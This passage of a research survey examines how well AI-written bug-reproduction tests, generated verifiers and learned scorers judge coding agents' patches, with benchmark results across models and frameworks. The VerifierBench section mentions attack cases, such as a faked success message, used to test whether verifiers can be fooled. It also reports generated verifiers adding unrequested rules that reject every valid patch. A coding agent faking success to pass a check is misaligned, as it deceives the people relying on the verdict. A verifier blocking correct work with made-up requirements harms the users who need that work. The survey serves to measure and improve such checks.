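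Python was the only language with an above-average success rate in all 12 combinations, while Go and C++ were below average in all 12. The order of the other languages is much less stable. Judging by the percentages, there were only 40 or 45 issues per language, so Claude Opus 5's scores on Java and C++ differ by one issue. Out of 40 issues, it reproduced 12 more in Python than in C++.

Kusama and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work, that models see more Python in training and that developers design agents with Python in mind. But the issues also differ between languages. The C++ projects average 994,000 lines of code, and their developers changed 294 lines of tests per issue, compared with 24 for Python. TypeScript, Go and C have only three repositories each, so their scores may reflect those projects as much as the language. Success rates were lower in most languages when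 the fix changed several files, but the length of the issue made no consistent difference.

### The same model in different frameworks

Changing the framework can matter more than changing the model. Kusama and colleagues ran four models in MSWE-agent and MOpenHands, two frameworks that other researchers had built for fixing issues. They also ran the OpenAI model in Codex and the Anthropic model in Claude Code, which are those companies' own agents.

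| Model | MSWE-agent | MOpenHands | Developer's own agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0% | 47.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 57.9% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.8% | 55.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6% | 48.2% | – |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 40 issues in MSWE-agent and 188 in MOpenHands. It produced any failing test for only 26% of issues in MSWE-agent, compared with 84% in MOpenHands. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands does better because the model can run ordinary commands and change course after seeing the output, while MSWE-agent has a more structured interface.

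A good framework can also make a cheap model competitive. In MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost less than two cents per issue and came within three points of Claude Sonnet 5, which cost 62 cents. Kusama and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5 only in Claude Code, where it cost $1.15 per issue and scored 65.3%. That score may well understate what Claude Opus 5 can do, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost seven points higher in MOpenHands than in Claude Code.

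### Good tests in bad company

Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.4% of the issues, 14 points more than its success rate. Of the 340 issues, it produced a test that failed on the old code for 303, produced a fail-to-pass test for 270, and met the full criterion for 222. The largest drop, 48 issues, came at the last step, where one test reproduced the bug but another failed on the reference patch.

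Deleting the faulty tests would fix the result for many of those issues, but identifying those tests requires a reference patch. A system that returns a single test, such as e-Otter++, largely avoids this problem but has only one chance to reproduce the issue.

Before a fix exists, a user can check only whether a generated test fails on the old code. Among the issues for which Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that did fail, 73% were successes, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Astra and 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in MSWE-agent. So even with the best system, a user who accepted every failing set of tests would be relying on a defective set about a quarter of the time.

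### Why tests fail on a correct fix

Some failures come from the conventions of a language or project. In Rust, 18 of the 45 issues concern command-line output or diagnostics, where a small mismatch makes a test fail. In one issue, the search tool ripgrep printed too many lines when a user combined a limit on matches with a request for surrounding context. The agent's test expected the right three lines, each with a line number, but its command didn't turn on line numbers, so the test failed both before and after the fix.

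In Java, reusing existing test code caused problems for agents. For example, the JSON library Jackson crashed with a null-pointer exception on a certain kind of interface. The agent tested this with one of the project's helper functions, which also checks for a specific security message. The developers' fix removed the crash, but the library then reported an ordinary error without that message, so the helper's check still failed.

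A C++ example shows that the criterion can reject good tests. For an issue in the testing framework Catch2, the agent wrote four tests, and all four passed once the fix was in place. But Catch2 has an existing test that compares the combined output of many tests with a saved copy. The four new tests changed that output, so the existing test failed and the agent got no credit. A person using the four tests to judge a patch could run them separately from the existing test.

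Another problem that occurred across languages is that an issue may leave out part of the setup because it was obvious to the person reporting it. A report about the JavaScript date library Day.js gave an exact timestamp and the expected output, "4 months ago". That output is right only near the date of the report, so a test has to hold the current time fixed and load two plugins. One run of MSWE-agent did both and succeeded, but other runs on the same issue submitted an empty test file or no test.

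Agents also spoiled tests that already worked. For the web framework Express, an agent correctly tested that the framework handles an error thrown inside an `async` function. The project's style checker flagged this, so the agent switched to an ordinary function that returns a rejected promise, which also signals a failed asynchronous operation. The developers' fix covers only functions declared `async`, so the revised test failed on it. A fix that handled every rejected promise would have passed, so the failure was partly due to the particular reference patch. Another agent, working on the compiler for the Pony language, had a correct test but then accidentally duplicated an existing test's definition, and the test file no longer compiled.

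Kusama and colleagues recommend checking a test again after each revision. Rerunning it on the old code isn't enough, because both of these spoiled tests still failed there. The agent would have to notice that the reason for the failure had changed, or keep the earlier version of the test and compare it with the new one.

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* classifies 435 failed Python tests from AssertFlip and the general-purpose agent OpenHands, each run with two small OpenAI models. Many of the errors were simple. The most common classes were mechanical failures, such as a missing test or a wrong file path, and faulty implementations, such as a wrong call or assertion. In one mechanical failure, a test for the library xarray had the right logic but expected two names in the opposite order. A third class was misunderstood requirements, as in a Django test that did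 not use the framework's migrations even though this was a stated requirement.

In the same study, adding advice to the issue text based on how the first test had failed improved 7 of 11 tests. The sample is small, and since all 11 had failed before, some might have improved on a second attempt without advice. The advice also depends on knowing what went wrong, which is harder to establish without a reference patch.

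### The record on Python

Success rates on Python rose quickly and then levelled off. The best system that Mündler and colleagues adapted in 2024, SWE-Agent+ with GPT-4, scored 18.5% on the SWT-Bench Lite leaderboard. On TDD-Bench Verified, IBM's Otter++ reached 37.0% in 2025, and e-Otter++ raised the record to 63.0% later that year. In September 2025, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reported 84% on the benchmark of the same name, where the previous best was 75.8%, by the OpenHands team. LogicStar, a company that helped create SWT-Bench, uses several agents and models to refine the tests and the fix together.

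Later specialized systems have scored lower. *ReProAgent* reached 70.3% on SWT-Bench Verified in July 2026. The best previous result it cites is 62.4%, well below both figures in LogicStar's announcement. *EvoOtter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.8% on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7, and 75.3% on TDD-Bench Verified. It makes small random changes to the suspect functions and favours tests whose output changes as a result. Its main advantage is that it makes fewer calls to the language model. Starting from eight draft tests, it needs about three more calls, whereas repairing each draft separately could take up to 80.

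Specialized workflows no longer have a clear lead over a strong recent model in a general-purpose agent. In December 2025 the model developer MiniMax published SWT-Bench scores of 80.7% for GPT-5.2, 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.5% on the Python part of Multi-SWT-Bench. The setups differ too much to rank these systems.

As of March 2026, Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen led the SWT-Bench Lite leaderboard with 89.1%, far above e-Otter++ at 52.5%. But it appears to belong to a separate category for systems that write stand-alone scripts instead of fitting a test into the project's own test framework. That task is easier because it avoids many of the mistakes with project conventions described above. A stand-alone script can still be used to judge a patch, though developers would have to convert it before adding it to their test suite.

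Mündler and colleagues found that systems that were better at fixing issues also tended to be better at reproducing them, but success at one task did not predict success at the other on the same issue. Different systems also reproduced different issues, so choosing the best result for each issue from the four best methods would have reproduced 71% more issues than the best method alone.

### Have the models seen the answers?

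All these benchmarks use public issues whose fixes and tests are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists reports of a model reproducing the developers' fix word for word for several issues in SWE-bench Verified, the source of both Verified test benchmarks. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much such exposure inflates scores for fixing issues. Without the issues it classed as contaminated, the top ten systems' scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, from which Kusama and colleagues built their benchmark.

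Generated tests show little sign of direct copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, finds that agents' successful test suites and the developers' own typically share only about 10% of their added lines. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites a similar finding for Otter and argues that contamination has a limited effect. But a model can benefit from having memorised the fix without copying a test, because the fix shows how the corrected code should behave, perhaps down to the wording of an error message.

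Ahmed and colleagues also tested EvoOtter on SWE-rebench, a separate collection of GitHub issues, where it succeeded for 66.3%, compared with 75.3% on TDD-Bench Verified. The model may have memorized more of TDD-Bench Verified, which researchers use more often, but SWE-rebench may also have harder issues or less familiar projects.

### Business software and Google's internal bugs

Success rates are lower still in some less familiar settings. Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard covers AL, a language for business applications. GitHub's Copilot agent with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 60.4% of attempts on average, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 37.6% of the issues. If all the issues were equally hard, it would have succeeded five times in a row on only about 8% of them, so some issues must be reliably easy for the agent. On the remaining issues it succeeded in a little over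 a third of attempts, so a single run is weak evidence of whether the agent can reproduce them.

The best-known evidence from private code is in *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), which used 80 human-reported bugs from Google's internal tracker. The paper's agent wrote a fail-to-pass test for 28% of them, compared with 10% for a version of Libro adapted to Google's code.

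These results predate the current models, so they don't show how Claude Opus 5 would do on the same bugs. Libro has also been tested on public code, where it reproduced 14.1% of the issues in SWT-Bench Lite with GPT-4. That is fairly close to its rate on Google's bugs, which suggests that much of the gap between Google's 28% and today's scores comes from weaker models and agents, and less of it from the code being private. The comparison is too rough to show how much each factor contributes, because Google's set has only 80 bugs and the two Libro tests used different models.

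## Do generated tests tell correct patches from wrong ones?

A test that reproduces an issue fails on the old code and passes once the reference patch is applied. A verifier has to judge other patches, and the same test can still pass on an incorrect one or fail on a correct one.

Some tests are too lenient. In the Java library where several `equals` methods wrongly treated two NaNs as equal, a test of one method reproduces the issue, but a patch that corrects only that method also passes. Coding agents often run the example from the report before they submit a patch, so most of their patches may handle that example whether or not they fix the underlying bug. A test that checks only the example would then pass nearly all of them.

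Other tests are too strict, like the developers' test in scikit-learn that required an exact warning message. If a model writes a test that happens to require the same wording as the developers' patch, the test passes on that reference patch but rejects every correct patch that words the message differently. A benchmark that checks tests against only the reference patch counts this test as a success.

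### Few tests separate the candidates

Researchers can only measure how well tests judge patches by running the tests on patches already known to be correct or wrong. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, did this for tests that help choose among an agent's patches. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a repository's existing tests and write a script of ten new ones. Their system discards patches that do worse on the regression tests, then scores each remaining patch by how many of the new tests it passes.

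A test can affect the choice between patches only if they get different results on it. Jain and colleagues measured how often this happens with tests from their own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Agentless. For each issue, they compared the top-ranked correct patch with the top-ranked wrong one. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the two, which means at most one test in a set of ten.

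A large fraction of the generated tests passed on the old code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Another large fraction failed even on the reference patch, mostly because of errors in the tests. Tests like these tend to give every candidate patch the same result.

A few tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, passed the wrong patch and failed the correct one. They were rare overall, but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues. That is enough to do harm because so few tests separate the patches at all. If only the correct patch passes one test in ten and only the wrong patch passes another, the two patches tie. Jain and colleagues therefore add a trained model's score, which can break ties.

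These measurements date from April 2025. Newer models reproduce many more issues, so probably fewer of their tests are defective in these basic ways. But later studies, which run tests on many more patches, still find frequent errors.

### Tests against real agents' patches

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They used the official tests to label each patch as correct or wrong, and the average task has 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. Twelve combinations of a model and an agent framework wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran each set of tests unchanged on every patch for that task. A set accepts a patch only if all its tests pass. If it gives no stable result, perhaps because it can't run, it gets no credit for accepting or rejecting the patch.

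The table shows five of the combinations. The last column is the share of tasks for which the tests reproduced the issue and judged every patch correctly.

| Model | Reproduced the issue | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Every verdict right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
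| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.6% | 61.7% | 84.7% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 367 issues but judged every patch correctly for only 57 of them. This standard is very demanding because one wrong verdict among 133 patches is enough to fail it. One mislabeled patch is also enough, so even perfect tests would fail on some tasks. The average rates are a better guide to how far to trust a verdict on a single patch. These tests rejected most wrong patches, but they also rejected between a third and 60% of the correct ones.

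Some of these false rejections probably come from tests that check for the wrong behavior. Even Claude Opus 5 failed to reproduce almost a third of the issues, and a test that fails on the reference patch will probably fail on many other correct patches. But a test that reproduces the issue can still give wrong verdicts, as one of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests shows.

The issue concerned the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. However, it also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for, so it rejected a correct patch. It also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. Across all patches for this issue, it accepted 49.1% of the correct ones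 and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones.

The issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses either, so a developer could reasonably say that the generated test was right to ignore it and that the official tests are too strict. Some of the errors in the table may likewise be labeling errors.

The labels may be least reliable on the tasks from DeepSWE, because Zhang and colleagues found that its official checks can accept incomplete patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 97% of the wrong patches on these tasks but accepted only 34% of the correct ones. On the tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, they rejected 83% of the wrong patches and accepted 79% of the correct ones. Some of the DeepSWE patches labelled correct may be incomplete, in which case a stricter test is right to reject them. Lu and colleagues screened the official tests with a language model and a manual review, but this removed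 only three of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

They also removed tasks whose issues a panel of models consistently reproduced. The remaining tasks are harder than average, so generated tests should do better on ordinary issues.

Training can make tests better at judging patches. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of another model writing tests, and compared two ways of choosing the examples. When they chose examples whose tests reproduced the issue, the trained model's tests accepted 44.0% of correct patches and rejected 59.0% of wrong ones. When they chose the same amount of data by how well the tests judged patches, the rates were 50.3% and 64.4%. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

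### Verifiers that reject everything

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models reject too much, and looked more closely at why. The benchmark gives a model a task and its environment, and the model writes a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. Of the 222 tasks, 47 are issues from SWE-bench Verified, 95 involve checking whether an agent made the right tool calls, and the other 80 mostly involve checking what an agent did in a simulated application, such as changing a customer's order.

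For each issue, the program receives a patch and a copy of the repository. It can run tests and inspect the patch, for example to see which files the patch changes. This gives the model more ways to catch cheating, but also to reject a good patch by mistake.

Yin and colleagues judge each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid cases include the reference solutions, versions with cosmetic changes, and alternative implementations. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished solutions, near misses, solutions that break something else, and attacks such as a faked success message. Each coding issue has about four valid patches and nine invalid ones.

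They also checked the cases and the official verifiers that supply the labels. For example, they removed or weakened one check in an official verifier and confirmed that the verdict changed for at least one case. They dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks, including three from SWE-bench Verified, because of defects in the source benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same agent framework, Pi. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. To score each model, they add these two percentages and subtract 100, so perfect verdicts score 100 and a program that always gives the same answer scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.1, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

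On the 47 coding issues, the models accepted an average of 40.2% of valid patches and rejected 90.6% of invalid ones. The average hides a wide range:

| Model | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
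| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |

Seventeen of the 19 models accepted none of the attacks on the coding issues. This is weak evidence of security, because one of the 17, GPT-5.1, also accepted none of the valid patches.

The agent framework also affects the score, though not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.8's overall score rose from 54.0 in Pi to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest of any model and framework combination. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 52.9 in Pi to 26.2 in Codex. The frameworks ran with different reasoning settings, so their tools and instructions may not be the only cause of these differences.

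A generated verifier usually accepts either all of a task's valid solutions or none of them. In detailed records for nine models, covering all three types of task, verifiers that rejected every solution they were given produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate run, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted every valid solution for 123 of the 222 tasks, some for 23, and none for 76.

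Because of this pattern, running a verifier once on a merged commit's reference patch would expose most bad verifiers. An open issue has no reference patch, so a user who sees the verifier reject every candidate can't tell whether the verifier is broken or all the candidates are wrong.

Some verifiers rejected valid patches because of the files they changed. For a Django issue about incorrect model references in queries, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected any patch that modified a file named `__init__.py`. This rule was apparently meant to protect the test setup, but Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with that name. All four valid patches changed such a file, and the program rejected them without running any tests. Three other programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the same issue accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the rule wasn't needed to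 catch the invalid ones.

For an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, two more of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected all four valid patches because the patches changed the library's 3D plotting code, which the task allowed. In both the Django and Matplotlib cases, the model had tested its program on a patch it had written as a correct fix. That patch passed, but it edited a different file.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a requirement is justified. For another Django issue, all four of GPT-6 Astra's programs required an internal helper function, `trim_docstring`, to remain available. The reference patch replaced it with a function from Python's standard library, so the programs rejected every valid patch. Other code might have depended on the old helper, and the task didn't specify whether to keep it, so Yin and colleagues left this case out of their list of unjustified checks.

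### Missing verdicts

A generated verifier can also fail to give a verdict. On a third Django issue, Kimi K3's program judged nine of 15 patches correctly and timed out on the other six. Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in their work on Veritas, which adds instructions to the coding agent OpenCode to help it write verifiers. The instructions include a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, meant to keep the agent from relying on anything else, and nine short rules on what to check and how to deliver the program. One rule is to make each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong solutions, for example by testing an error's type instead of its exact message.

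They compared Veritas with seven ordinary agent frameworks on 138 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model, GLM-5.2, throughout. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the verdicts agree with the official ones beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patches on which the two verdicts agree, and pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. If the generated verifier passes a share v of the patches and the official tests pass a share l, then pₑ = vl + (1 − v)(1 − l). Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

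Suppose 100 of 300 patches are correct. A verifier that rejects all 300 agrees with the official tests two thirds of the time, but its kappa is 0. A verifier that passes 76 of the correct patches and 12 of the wrong ones agrees 88% of the time. It passes 88 patches in all, so chance agreement is about 57%, and its kappa is (0.88 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about 0.72.

Veritas also scored 0.720, and the ordinary frameworks ranged from 0.396 for Gemini CLI to 0.693 for Pi. Zhang and colleagues counted each missing verdict as wrong, which strongly affects these scores. In another run, Veritas scored 0.741 and left 15 patches without a verdict. When they removed the list of evidence, the score fell to 0.579 and the missing verdicts rose to 46. Among the patches with a verdict, kappa fell only from 0.807 to 0.779, so the list mainly helped the agent deliver a working verifier and did little to improve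 its verdicts.

Veritas led Pi by only 0.027, slightly more than the difference between Veritas's two runs, and Zhang and colleagues had used these issues while developing Veritas. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Codex scored 0.720 and Veritas 0.692. On these issues, a good general-purpose agent seems to do about as well as the specialized system.

The patches in this comparison were constructed, not written by real agents, and were easy to judge. Zhang and colleagues had used them to check the official tests. They were the reference patch, an empty patch, and usually the reference patch with one line removed. Any test that reproduces the issue classifies the first two correctly, because an empty patch leaves the old code unchanged. Only the patch with the missing line is harder to judge. Since the reference is the only correct patch in the set, a verifier that rejects every other correct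 solution would not score any lower.

VerifierBench has more variety, but its patches are constructed too. For the Django issue about model references, the four valid patches were the reference repair and surface variations of it. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 accepted 79.5% of valid patches in VerifierBench but 40.6% in SWEPatchTest, although the agent frameworks and task difficulty also differed.

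How researchers construct wrong patches also greatly affects how many the tests detect. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent introduce realistic faults into code and compared these with the faults that conventional methods produce. Generated tests detected an average of 71.04% of the conventional faults, but only 39.81% of the realistic ones.

### How far to trust an accepted patch

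When fewer of the candidate patches are correct, the same error rates leave a larger share of wrong patches among those accepted. VerifierBench's overall rates for GPT-6 Astra show how large this effect can be. The model accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. It accepted slightly less than the remaining 5.4% of invalid solutions, because that figure includes cases with no verdict.

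Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 50 are correct. The verifier accepts about 34 correct patches and 3 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted patches are correct. If only 10 of the 100 are correct, it accepts about 7 correct patches and 5 wrong ones, and the share falls to about 58%.

If a share c of the patches is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of the correct patches and a share b of the wrong ones, then ac / (ac + b(1 − c)) of the accepted patches are correct. The table applies this formula to four sets of published rates, counting every missing verdict on a wrong patch as an acceptance.

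| Verifier and benchmark | Accepted patches correct, if 50 of 100 are correct | If 10 of 100 are correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, VerifierBench, coding issues | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, VerifierBench, all tasks | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5, SWEPatchTest | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWEPatchTest | 81% | 33% |

With the rates from real agents' patches, about two thirds of accepted patches would be wrong if only one candidate in ten were correct. A verifier that looks reliable on easy issues can therefore be far less reliable on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

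GPT-6 Astra's verifier also rejects about 16 of the 50 correct patches in the example. This does little harm if another correct patch for the same issue passes. But one verifier judges all the candidates for an issue, so its mistakes tend to cluster on the same issues. If it rejects every candidate, generating more won't help unless the model also writes a new verifier.

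## How does a trained model score a patch without running it, and how accurate is it?

A learned scorer receives a patch, usually with the trajectory that led to it, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. It runs no code, so it can judge patches when a repository has no test for the issue or cannot be built. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that only 28.1% of about 365,000 small pull requests from popular Python projects changed any tests. Their model scored a patch in less than a second on two GPUs, while running the tests for a SWE-bench Verified issue took about 50 seconds on average.

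A learned scorer avoids the main weakness of generated tests, which often reject every correct patch for an issue because of one unjustified requirement. But models that judge patches by reading them tend to accept too many wrong patches.

### Turning YES or NO into a score

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, set out the recipe that most later scorers follow. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 Python issues with working environments and tests, from repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench. The recipe has four steps:

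1. Run coding agents on the issues and save their trajectories.
2. Run the tests on each final patch, and label the trajectory YES if they pass and NO if they fail.
3. Train a language model to produce the right label after reading a trajectory and a question about whether the agent resolved the request.
4. To score a new trajectory, give it to the model with the same question and read off the probabilities of YES and NO as the next token.

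Software usually reports these probabilities as logarithms. If they are l_yes and l_no, the score is

r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(l_yes) gives 1 / (1 + exp(l_no − l_yes)), so the score depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If they are −0.2 for YES and −1.7 for NO, the difference is 1.5, so YES is about 4.5 times as probable as NO and the score is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. If the logarithm for NO were 1.5 higher instead, the score would be 0.18, and equal probabilities would give 0.5.

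The labels come from tests, so the model also learns the tests' mistakes. For example, a scikit-learn patch that made the `copy` argument work but lacked the exact deprecation warning would get the label NO.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these errors by dropping issues that no agent had solved, since their tests may be too strict. This can't remove lenient tests, which agents pass easily. Shum and colleagues also expect a large and varied training set to average out the remaining noise. That should work for random errors, but if tests in many projects miss the same kinds of mistake, the model will learn to miss them too.

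### The early scorers

Pan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a scorer, using 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. Some came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest from the agent whose patches the scorer would later judge. That agent resolved 20.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue, and 32.0% when the scorer chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the issues, so the scorer achieved about half of the possible gain.

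The mix of agents in the training data made a large difference. With eight attempts, a scorer trained on both kinds of trajectory reached about 27%, but one trained only on GPT-4o and Claude trajectories levelled off at around 22%. A scorer seems to need examples of mistakes by the agent it will judge.

Jain and colleagues used the same recipe for R2E-Gym's scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model, and gave it the final patch as well as the trajectory. Using the scorer to choose among 26 attempts raised their agent's result from 34.4% with one attempt to 42.8%. Perfect selection from the same attempts would have given 64.4%.

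*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a scorer for the agent framework OpenHands that outputs a number directly instead of choosing between YES and NO. In training, the final step of an attempt has a target of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and each earlier step has 0.99 times the target of the step after it. Fifty steps before the end of a successful attempt, the target is therefore about 0.61. This trains the model to score unfinished attempts too, which could eventually help an agent decide what to do next. Using the scorer to choose among five finished attempts raised OpenHands's score on SWE-Bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%.

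Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents a coding agent that shares its name with the benchmark described earlier. The agent resolved 42.2% of the issues with one attempt and 59% when a learned scorer and generated tests were used together to select from several attempts. At least one of 16 attempts was correct for 71.0% of the issues.

The table compares these scorers with SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues trained on far more trajectories.

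| Scorer | Training trajectories | Repositories | Longest input in tokens | Input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,636 | 11 | 32,000 | Trajectory |
| R2E-Gym | 5,700 | 10 | 32,000 | Trajectory and patch |
| OpenHands (2025) | Not disclosed | 11 | 32,000 | Trajectory |
| DeepSWE | Not disclosed | 10 | 76,000 | Trajectory and patch |
| SWE-RM | About 100,000 | About 170 | 256,000 | Trajectory and patch |

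### What a larger training set buys

SWE-RM starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable.

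In a test on 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-RM raised the share of issues Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolved from 51.6% to 62.0%, or 52 more issues. It raised the share for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, or 38 more issues.

Part of the gain comes from accepting long trajectories. Shum and colleagues tested scorers with different input limits. At 32,000 tokens, a scorer could process only 12.5% of the trajectories, and the patches it chose resolved 67.4% of the issues, barely more than a single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens increased coverage to 88.3% and the share of issues resolved to 70.6%. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were 99.5% and 73.0%. Doubling the limit again raised the resolved share to 74.4%, although there were almost no more trajectories to cover, so a difference of one or two points in these experiments may be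 noise.

The number of training examples matters most when there are many candidates. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes did worse as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to score highest and be selected. Performance improved up to about 25,000 examples. Increasing the number to 100,000 improved selection little, but it separated the scores of correct and wrong patches more clearly and improved calibration.

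Shum and colleagues measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the scores into ten bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of trajectories that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |correct_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of trajectories in band b, n is the total, correct_b is the share of the band that is correct, and score_b is its average score. Suppose 60 of 100 trajectories score about 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other 40 score about 0.3 and 20% are correct. Both bands are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. A scorer trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. The final SWE-RM had an ECE of 0.051 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.047 on Qwen3-Coder-Max, so its scores were off by about five percentage points on average.

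The next table shows how the mix of training data affected results on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's trajectories. The three groups of rows come from separate experiments, so comparisons are fairest within a group.

| Training data | AUC | ECE | Issues resolved, best of 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two correct examples per wrong one | 80.5% | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| Equal numbers | 78.2% | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| Eight wrong examples per correct one | 77.8% | 0.349 | 60.2% |
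| From Qwen3-Coder-Flash only | 78.5% | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 only | 77.8% | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| From both | 80.4% | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| SWE-rebench issues | 81.4% | 0.076 | 61.2% |
| SWE-smith issues | 78.1% | 0.033 | 58.4% |
| SWE-Gym issues | 77.6% | 0.087 | 58.8% |
| All three sources | 80.7% | 0.067 | 61.2% |

These choices changed AUC by only a few points, but the worst ECE was ten times the best. The ratio of correct to wrong examples has the largest effect on calibration, probably because the model learns how common correct patches are. With eight wrong examples per correct one, 11% of the training set is correct. A scorer that gave every patch 0.11 would have an ECE of 0.56 on patches from Qwen3-Coder-Max, 67% of which are correct. The scorer trained on that set had a measured ECE of 0.54. Lowering all the scores together hardly changes their order, so it affects AUC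 and selection much less than calibration.

A scorer calibrated on one agent may also be overconfident on harder issues, where fewer patches are correct. SWE-RM was about equally well calibrated on its two main test agents, whose success rates differ by 15 points, but both agents worked on the same 500 issues.

The evidence for mixing data is weaker. Combining two agents' trajectories gave the best AUC for both Qwen3-Coder models, but for Qwen3-Coder-Max it gave the worst selection result of the three options, by two to four issues. Training on SWE-rebench alone gave selection results as good as training on all three sources. Shum and colleagues still chose a mixture, mainly from SWE-rebench, for its balance of quality, calibration and size.

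### Good AUC, poor choices

The older scorers did poorly at choosing from the same sets of 32 candidates. Choosing with the SWE-Gym scorer resolved 51.2% of the issues for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 65.4% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, slightly less than a single attempt by each agent. Choosing with the DeepSWE scorer resolved 53.2% and 66.2%. Yet the SWE-Gym scorer's AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash was 77.6%, almost the same as SWE-RM's 78.3%.

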